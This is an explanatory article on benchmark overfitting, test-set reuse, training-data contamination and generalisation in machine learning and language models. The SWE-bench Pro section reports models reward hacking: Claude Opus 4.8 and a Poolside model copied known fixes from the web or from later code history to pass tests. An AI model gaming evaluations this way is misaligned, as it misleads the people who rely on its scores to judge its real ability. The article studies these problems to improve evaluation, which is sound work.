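Rebuilt tests always mix the effects of adapting to the original test with those of some change in the data. Kaggle competitions largely avoid this problem because the company normally splits a single set of items at random into a public set for the leaderboard and a private set that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) used each submission's private score to estimate its performance on the whole population. If public scores were systematically higher than private ones, that would suggest adaptive overfitting.

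They analysed 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which were scored by plain accuracy. They compared scores rather than ranks because hundreds of entrants may be nearly tied, so small random differences between the two parts of the test set can reshuffle the leaderboard without any overfitting.

For the accuracy competitions, they made three increasingly strict comparisons. They plotted private against public accuracy for all submissions, then for the top 10% by public accuracy, which should be the most adapted to the public items. Finally, they calculated how often a random division of the same items would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

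In the first comparison, all but one of the competitions lay close to the diagonal where the two scores are equal. Among the top submissions the deviations were more varied but small. One of the larger ones came from a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items. There, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about 1 point. A single attacker with that many submissions could in principle have produced an error of order √(k/n), or 64 points, while the bound for models fixed in advance is 1.1 points. (Many teams shared those submissions, so no one team had anything like that much feedback.)

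In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, the strictest comparison did find gaps between public and private scores that were larger than chance would usually produce. This deviation from chance was largest for the top submissions and smallest for each team's first submission, as mild adaptive overfitting would produce. But the calculation assumes each submission has its own random split, whereas real submissions share one split and often resemble each other. Also, with hundreds of thousands of items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to mislead anyone about which submissions were good.

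Five accuracy competitions had much larger average gaps, and each had a flaw that could explain it:

- In a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private items did not come from the same distribution.
- A competition on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
- One competition had a public test of 90 items.
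- Two others had private tests of 209 and 100 items.

In these five, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have made it larger. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse. They also question whether limiting test set reuse helps much, since unrepresentative splits caused more trouble than adaptation.

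The evidence doesn't fully support that second suggestion. Kaggle entrants had a reason not to optimise for the public score alone, because they knew that private scores would decide the prize. People trying to publish a record on a public benchmark lack this incentive. The study does show that a test set can stay useful after thousands of submissions when entrants care about a score they can't see.

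### Models that make the same mistakes

Blum and Hardt attribute this resilience to builders using a leaderboard much as the Ladder does, paying attention only to clear improvements. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, add that the models are alike. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers from Recht's study and found that, on average, a pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. The figure would have been 62% if models of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently. The 66 models were all right on 27.8% of the pictures and all wrong on 4.7%.

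Similarity helps because chance in the selection of test pictures tends to raise or lower similar models' scores together. Suppose two models are equally accurate on the population, and a builder keeps the one that scores higher on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. Their scores can differ only through pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 15% of the test, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(0.15/50,000), or 0.17 percentage points. At 38%, the share expected if the models made mistakes independently, it is 0.28 points. Choosing the higher scorer therefore gains less from chance when the models are similar. Wacky boosting is not limited in this way because it submits random lists, whose errors overlap only by chance.

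Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a researcher could score on those 50,000 pictures and still have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. If the models are fixed in advance and have ImageNet's average accuracy, the standard union bound gives 257,397. Accounting for the 85% agreement raises this about fourfold. If they also assume that some pictures are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number reaches about 100 million. Real models don't make independent mistakes on the harder pictures, and they think this probably makes the true number even higher.

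Agreement was even closer among network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which used earlier results to choose new designs. Twenty randomly selected designs from that search averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%.

These figures alone can't explain why adaptive reuse did so little harm. Two exact scores on 50,000 pictures can combine in about 2.5 billion ways, already more than 100 million, and each combination could lead to a different third model. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for adaptive choices, but it requires a fairly small set of reference models to resemble everything the builder might have submitted. They measured only models that people or search programs actually produced. It seems plausible that the alternatives would have been similar too, because researchers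 train most networks by the same methods on the same data, but that is an assumption about how researchers behave.

### Many classes make guessing less informative

A random guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, while a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is right once in a thousand. Most wrong guesses rule out only one of the many possible labels, so the score of a random list says little about the answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, turned this into a bound. Take an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, makes k submissions on n items with m equally likely classes, and sees exact scores. With high probability, the attacker's best lead over guessing is at most of order

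max{ √(k log n/(mn)), (k log n)/n }

When k is below about n/m, the first term is larger, and the attacker needs about m times as many submissions to gain the same lead as on a two-class test. For ImageNet, ignoring logarithms, this holds only up to about 50 submissions. Above that, the second term, k/n, is larger, but it is still smaller than the two-class √(k/n). With 5,000 submissions, the two are 10% and 32%. Feldman and colleagues found an attack that matches the second term, but it needs access to the test pictures and in general takes too much computation to be practical. Their efficient attack, a weighted vote among random lists, gains a lead of order √(k/n)/m.

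People who build models usually start with some knowledge of the right answers. A good ImageNet model is right about 75% of the time, and when it is wrong, its second guess is often correct. An attacker can therefore choose between the model's top two guesses for each picture, which makes the problem close to a two-class test. Feldman and colleagues tried several such shortcuts on ImageNet, and their best attack overfitted by about 3 points in 5,000 submissions. A researcher honestly trying to improve a model would be unlikely to overfit that much by accident.

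Having many classes can't be the main reason that test-set reuse did so little harm elsewhere. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and showed no more overfitting than ImageNet. Roelofs and colleagues also found broadly the same agreement between public and private scores in the forty Kaggle competitions that used AUC, a measure normally applied to two-class problems. Similarity between models and selective attention to scores could have limited the harm in all these cases. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several such mechanisms, and Recht's results gave little reason to prefer one over another.

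### Rankings may hold where scores do not

All this evidence concerns information about test items that leaks through scores. The rebuilt benchmarks and the competitions came with separate training data, and the models in these studies mostly learned from it. A language model trained on a large crawl of the web may have read the test questions, or thousands of similar ones, before anybody scores it. In that case, the number of submissions is a poor guide to how closely the model fits the test, and the reassuring results for ImageNet and Kaggle don't apply.

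Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle, similarity and many-classes papers, argues more narrowly in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the older benchmarks' main scientific product was the ranking of models, not the scores. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies generally do not carry over between datasets.

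Because the ranking of models was stable, someone choosing between two network designs could have relied on the old ImageNet test, unless the two were nearly tied. But the best model's error was 17% on the old pictures and 28% on the new ones, so the old test would have misled someone who needed a classifier that was wrong less than 20% of the time.

Hardt doesn't think rankings of language models are reliable either. A weaker model may rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test, just as a weaker student may score higher by cramming. The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarises his view that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

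One fix he recommends is to give every model the same extra training on a task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Rankings on one benchmark poorly predicted rankings on another before the extra training, but agreed much better on every benchmark after it. This method ranks models by how well they learn a task, which may differ from how well they do it as released. A buyer who plans to use a model without further training therefore still needs the ordinary score.

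Hardt's essay describes another problem with leaderboards that combine many tasks. Adding weak models to some popular ones can change the order of the leaders, because combining rankings from different tasks involves the same trade-offs as combining votes. Equal preparation might also ease this problem. After the extra training, Zhang and colleagues found that the table of scores was close to rank one, meaning that multiplying one number for each model by one for each benchmark nearly reproduced it. If that held exactly, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, so there would be no conflicting rankings to combine.

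## How language models come to fit published test questions

Contamination is the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. It is hard to avoid for language models because the web pages that developers gather for training include test questions, answers and worked solutions.

Besides contamination, a model's score can be misleadingly high because the model practised on the same kind of question, because its developer chose the highest-scoring of several versions, or because the model found answers online during the test. A check that detects one of these problems can miss the others.

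| Route | What the model gains | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items in the training data | Answers to those items | Asking it to recall their exact text, or a newly written twin test |
| Reworded items and discussed solutions | Answers or methods for those items | A twin test, or items dated after training |
| Training on the same kind of task | Skill at that kind of question, including its format | Giving every model the same task training |
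| Choosing the best of several private variants | Good luck on the scored items | Rescoring the chosen variant on fresh items |
| Finding answers online during the test | Fixes or answers it might not have produced | Closing off access, or reading the record of its actions |

### Copied and reworded questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model trained on this problem and its answer may return 624 without calculating it, but the memorised answer would be wrong if the letters were four pages long.

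Developers commonly try to prevent models from fitting published test questions by deleting training text that shares a long run of words with a test item. But a web page might reword a test item so that James posts three pages to both Ann and Tom every Tuesday and Friday. The answer is the same, but the filter finds no long run of matching words. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier evidence that rewording test items gets them past such filters. Datasets built from a benchmark can also carry its content into training without an exact copy.

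Some developers now look for reworded copies too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. That is about 5 million possible pairs. A full web crawl would produce vastly more, so checking it as carefully would take far more work. The comparison also left out the reference answers, so a similar check on web pages could miss a page that explains a solution without restating the problem.

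People outside the company that trained a model usually can't search its training data, so they have to look for signs of test items in the model's output. One way is to give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If it returns the exact wording, including details that nobody could guess, it has almost certainly seen the text. If it doesn't, it may still have learned the answer from a paraphrase. Recall also doesn't show how much seeing the test items raised the model's score.

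Another check compares a model's accuracy on problems written before and after its training data ends. If the data ends in December, the model can't have memorised a problem that someone first wrote in February. A drop in accuracy on the later problems would suggest that it had memorised some of the earlier ones. But the later problems may be harder, and some may be old problems in a new form. A model that can browse the web may also find the answers to later problems if somebody has posted them by the time it takes the test.

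### GSM1k, a newly written twin

A twin test is a new set of questions meant to match the old ones so closely that a drop in accuracy has few explanations other than models having fit the old questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a twin test for GSM8k similar to the one Recht and colleagues had built for ImageNet.

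To write each GSM1k problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8k problems that needed a given number of steps, then wrote a new one that needed the same number, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. After this check and a quality audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 drafts remained. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

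People could barely tell the new problems from those in GSM8k. When annotators had to find the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, and chance would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

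The newer models lost up to 8 points on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no loss. With 1,205 items and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about 2.3 points either way, or about 3.2 for the difference between two tests of that size. A 2-point loss in one model is therefore weak evidence, but an 8-point loss, or a pattern of losses throughout a family, is hard to attribute to chance.

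Even the models whose scores dropped sharply had some real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k but still solved more than half of them, so fitting GSM8k had inflated its score but did not account for most of it.

To see whether memorisation explained the losses, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8k test questions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. For each question they calculated

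(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. A model usually gives a higher value to text it has trained on. The rank correlation between this value and the loss on GSM1k was 0.36, so memorisation probably played a part, but some of the exceptions are more informative than the correlation.

Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k, but a relatively low likelihood of generating the GSM8k questions. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, which may have passed on GSM8k's reasoning without its questions. The Llemma models had a high likelihood of generating the questions, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but their accuracy dropped very little. A few test questions in the training data therefore don't necessarily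 raise a score, and a model can fit a test without being trained on its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

The researchers considered two reasons why the leading models lost so little. Their developers might have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models might have become good enough at school mathematics that remembered answers no longer mattered. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a leading model could still gain from memorised answers on a test it finds difficult.

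### Practice on the same kind of task

A twin test can't reveal a gain that raises scores on both the original test and the twin. If a developer adds 100,000 multiple-choice questions to a model's training data, the model may improve on every multiple-choice test, including those not yet written. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had much more of this training than others.

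One study compared 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8k. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports had begun to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training run.

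They then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8k about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, as you would expect if the newer ones had already had a lot of similar training. Models with more training compute still scored higher, so the extra training hadn't just raised every model to the same maximum score.

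This could still have been a coincidence, so the researchers tried to create the gap themselves. They used only older models and trained copies of the larger ones on the task. The trained copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k, slightly more than the gaps between the actual older and newer models. When they trained both groups on the task, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

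They also had evidence that memorised questions were not the main cause of the gap on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method is to calculate which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Practice at choosing from a list explains this better than memorisation does, because the questions were the same in both formats and a model that had memorised their answers should have had some advantage in both.

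Both studies include GSM8k, which allows a rough comparison. Practice accounted for about 19 points of the difference between the two generations of models, while the largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points. Someone who used only GSM1k would have concluded that most models were fine and missed the larger effect. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models. However, the 2026 study of 61 models in the previous section suggests that unequal preparation still distorts rankings.

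### The best of several private variants

A developer can also gain from luck without training on anything related to the test. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few preferred companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers.

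In their simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Some of that gain could be deserved, because one variant may be better than the rest. But the researchers also submitted identical models to the real site, and the extra entries still raised the best score, which can only be luck when the models are the same.

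Picking the variant that scores highest on a fixed test tends to inflate the winning score. Suppose a developer has ten variants that would each solve 80% of an endless supply of problems, and scores them on 500. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of ten independent scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 2.8 points. Real variants make similar mistakes, so they would gain less. Searching the training data for test questions would not detect this gain, but it would disappear on average if the developer rescored the winner on fresh problems. If the developer also uses each round of scores to design the next variants, adaptive overfitting can add to the gain.

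### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming from 2024 until early 2026. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. The programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, is public, and so is the discussion around it.

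OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark. It had created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version.

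This time it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. In one of these, the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail.
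- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one, the original programmer had fixed three faults together, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other 7 had various other flaws.

OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they audited, or 59.4%. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may include more flawed ones, but it would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to them. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tests can cause such failures.

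OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, which involved the Django software, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Some of these solutions may not have come from memory of the test, because a model could sometimes guess an unstated detail or learn it from ordinary documentation.

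In a wider check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases.

All three models recalled some tasks in detail. GPT-5.2 reproduced the core of a gold patch after a short hint from the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the task description and the exact code change.

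These examples are convincing evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks or on the public code behind them. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected tasks and didn't estimate what each model would have scored without the exposure. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are. OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised fixes, though.

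Flawed tests and memorised solutions make each other worse. When the tests require a function name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the gold patch will pass where a good programmer may fail. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is less than 3 points above the record at the time. Near that limit, memory and lucky guesses could easily decide which model came first. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

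### SWE-bench Pro and fixes found during the test

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. In February, OpenAI searched it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. OpenAI still withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 because so many of the tasks were broken, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains.

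The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

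Some of these flaws raise scores, because an incomplete fix can pass if the tests don't cover the whole request. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. In roughly another 25%, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of them by working out what the tests required, remembering the fix or finding it.

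Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools and a model called Composer 2.5. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the test's designers didn't intend. Cursor had an AI auditor read the full record of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the 731 tasks, at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor did not know which attempts had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones, usually from the public web and sometimes from later versions of the code left in the test environment.

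Cursor then removed the later history and blocked nearly all internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than a point.

These figures also show that a model may look up an answer it could have produced itself. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could therefore apparently pass most of those tasks without the lookup, although the restrictions couldn't stop it from remembering fixes from its training.

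Lookups can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with normal access but by only 6.0 with restricted access, less than half the apparent improvement.

Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so bias against rivals is a less likely explanation. GPT models generally had smaller drops. The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, so copied fixes may not explain the whole drop. Jain adds that models tried to find answers more often when told to keep working without stopping, and that the maintainers of the original SWE-bench have since removed later history from its test environments.

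Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that the model had been copying fixes from later in the code's history.

### Progress on private questions

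Contamination can't account for all the recent progress, because scores have also risen steeply on questions that organisers keep private. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the highest score by a leading model on the semi-private set was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had risen from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%. Epoch AI, which runs that test, had corrected the tier and cut it from 50 problems to 43 in the meantime, but these changes could hardly explain such a large rise.

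Neither result rules out training on similar tasks, since a developer can write puzzles or mathematics problems of the same kind without seeing the private ones. Private questions can also leak. To test other companies' models, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k to those companies' computers and trust them not to train on it.

Some evidence seems to suggest that privacy doesn't help much. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks and found no significant difference between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have scores too close to tell apart and near the highest yet seen. They compared the best score with the fifth best:

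R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, which is too few to show much. The strongest possible result in favour of privacy would have been for none of the four to be among the 29. That would happen about 6% of the time if the 29 were spread at random over all 60, so a simple count could not have met the usual 5% threshold. The researchers compared the index itself, which contains more information than a count, but four benchmarks are still a very small group.

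A private test can become saturated without contamination. If five models master it without having seen the questions, their scores will still bunch together near the top. The index compares scores at one moment, so it doesn't measure how long models took to reach them. The study gives some reason to doubt that privacy alone keeps a benchmark able to distinguish the best models, but it doesn't show that private scores are as inflated as public ones or that private benchmarks saturate as fast.

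The number of saturated benchmarks depends partly on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a test has 10,000 items and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. The calculation treats the test as having 100 items and gives an index of 0.47, or moderate saturation. With all 10,000 items, the index would be practically zero, because a 4-point difference would be easy to detect. When the researchers used the full item count for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% remained in the same category.

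The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of items. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to any fixed test, even without leaks, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The link with the number of items comes partly from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores.

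Keeping test questions private also stops outsiders from finding broken ones. The Decoder's readers could have looked up the flawed SWE-bench tasks, but only people with access can check a private set, and those sets contain errors too. Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. As a compromise, Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. They also set aside a few extra problems outside the test in case the main set leaked before then.

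## Why withholding a test favours general solutions, and when it does not

Keeping test questions private helps keep the score valid, but it is less obvious why it would improve the models. A network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of training items, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Held-out items are not used in that calculation, so they can't directly move the network towards a general solution.

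Held-out tests can favour general solutions indirectly, in three ways. Builders can test finished models and keep the methods whose models pass. They can train on varied or changing items, which makes memorising answers harder than learning the rule behind them. And a learner that understands instructions may prepare for an unseen test if told to expect one.

### Builders keep the methods that pass

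Researchers usually judge a new method by comparing its score on a held-out test with earlier scores, as Liao, Taori and colleagues note in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as the only mechanism that moderates the field's research.

Research on game-playing agents has often lacked this filter. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training adjusts them to earn more reward. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the most common benchmarks encouraged researchers to test agents on the environments they had trained on. Researchers also seldom used the standard techniques against overfitting, presumably because these bring no visible benefit when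 the training and test levels are the same. Once Cobbe and colleagues separated the two, several techniques raised the test score. Penalising large parameters and covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles both helped, but making the agent's actions more random helped most.

A held-out test can also help developers choose between methods with similar training scores. After training on 500 levels of a game, a small network solved 97.9% of those levels and a deeper one solved 99.2%. On unseen levels, the small network solved 70.5% and the deeper one solved 80.3%.

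However, builders can only choose among the methods they have thought of. Choosing one of 16 candidates also transmits at most 4 bits of information about the test. That makes the test hard to overfit, but it limits how much a model can learn from one round of selection.

### Memorising answers or learning the rule

Suppose a learner has to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. It could store each training problem and its answer in a lookup table. The two numbers take about 20 bits and the answer about 11, so each entry takes about 31 bits. Or it could store a rule for column addition, which might take 1,000 bits however many problems it has to solve.

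| Training sums | Lookup table | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 100 | 3,100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 310,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

From the 33rd sum on, the rule is shorter than the table. It also works on the 990,000 sums missing from a table of 10,000. If the builder keeps generating new sums during training, the table becomes even less worthwhile, because an entry helps only when the same sum comes up again.

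Neural networks have a limited capacity for arbitrary facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. As they increased the size of the training dataset, models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less about individual items and began to generalise. At that rate, 100,000 parameters could hold about 11,600 entries of the addition table. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small networks trained on random labels, so the point at which memory runs out depends heavily on the set-up.

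The variety of the training items creates the pressure towards general solutions, and would do so even if nobody ran a test. Withholding the test matters because builders who can't train on its items have to find or generate others. The test then shows whether those items were varied enough.

### What CoinRun and Procgen showed

Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect of variety with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could draw the training and test levels from the same distribution. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, either on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table shows the average percentage of levels solved over five runs.

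| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

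With 100 training levels, both networks scored about 33 points lower on unseen levels than on training levels. With 16,000, the gap was 1.7 points for the small network and 0.3 for the deeper one. As the number of training levels grew, the small network's score on them fell by 10 points, while its score on unseen levels rose by 21. This is consistent with the network lacking the capacity to memorise so many levels. But training time was fixed, so an agent with 16,000 levels also had far less practice on each one. The results could therefore reflect limited memory, limited practice, or both.

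The number of training levels agents needed before they did as well on unseen levels varied a lot between games. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still did 12 points worse on unseen ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised the training score too, perhaps because skills learned on easy levels helped with hard ones.

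The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark, where an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

In Procgen, larger networks generalised better than smaller ones, even though they have more room to memorise. Limited capacity can therefore be only part of why networks generalise. The training algorithm also matters, because gradient descent tends to find simple functions even when a network has room for complicated ones.

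### Language models after reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can check. *RLVE* (2025) describes an experiment with "environments", programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers. The researchers trained four models on collections of different sizes and tested them on 50 environments kept out of training. Models trained on larger collections consistently scored better. The number of problems can't explain this, because a single environment can generate an endless supply.

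*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result. A model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. This is weaker evidence because the synthetic problems differed from the real ones in more than variety.

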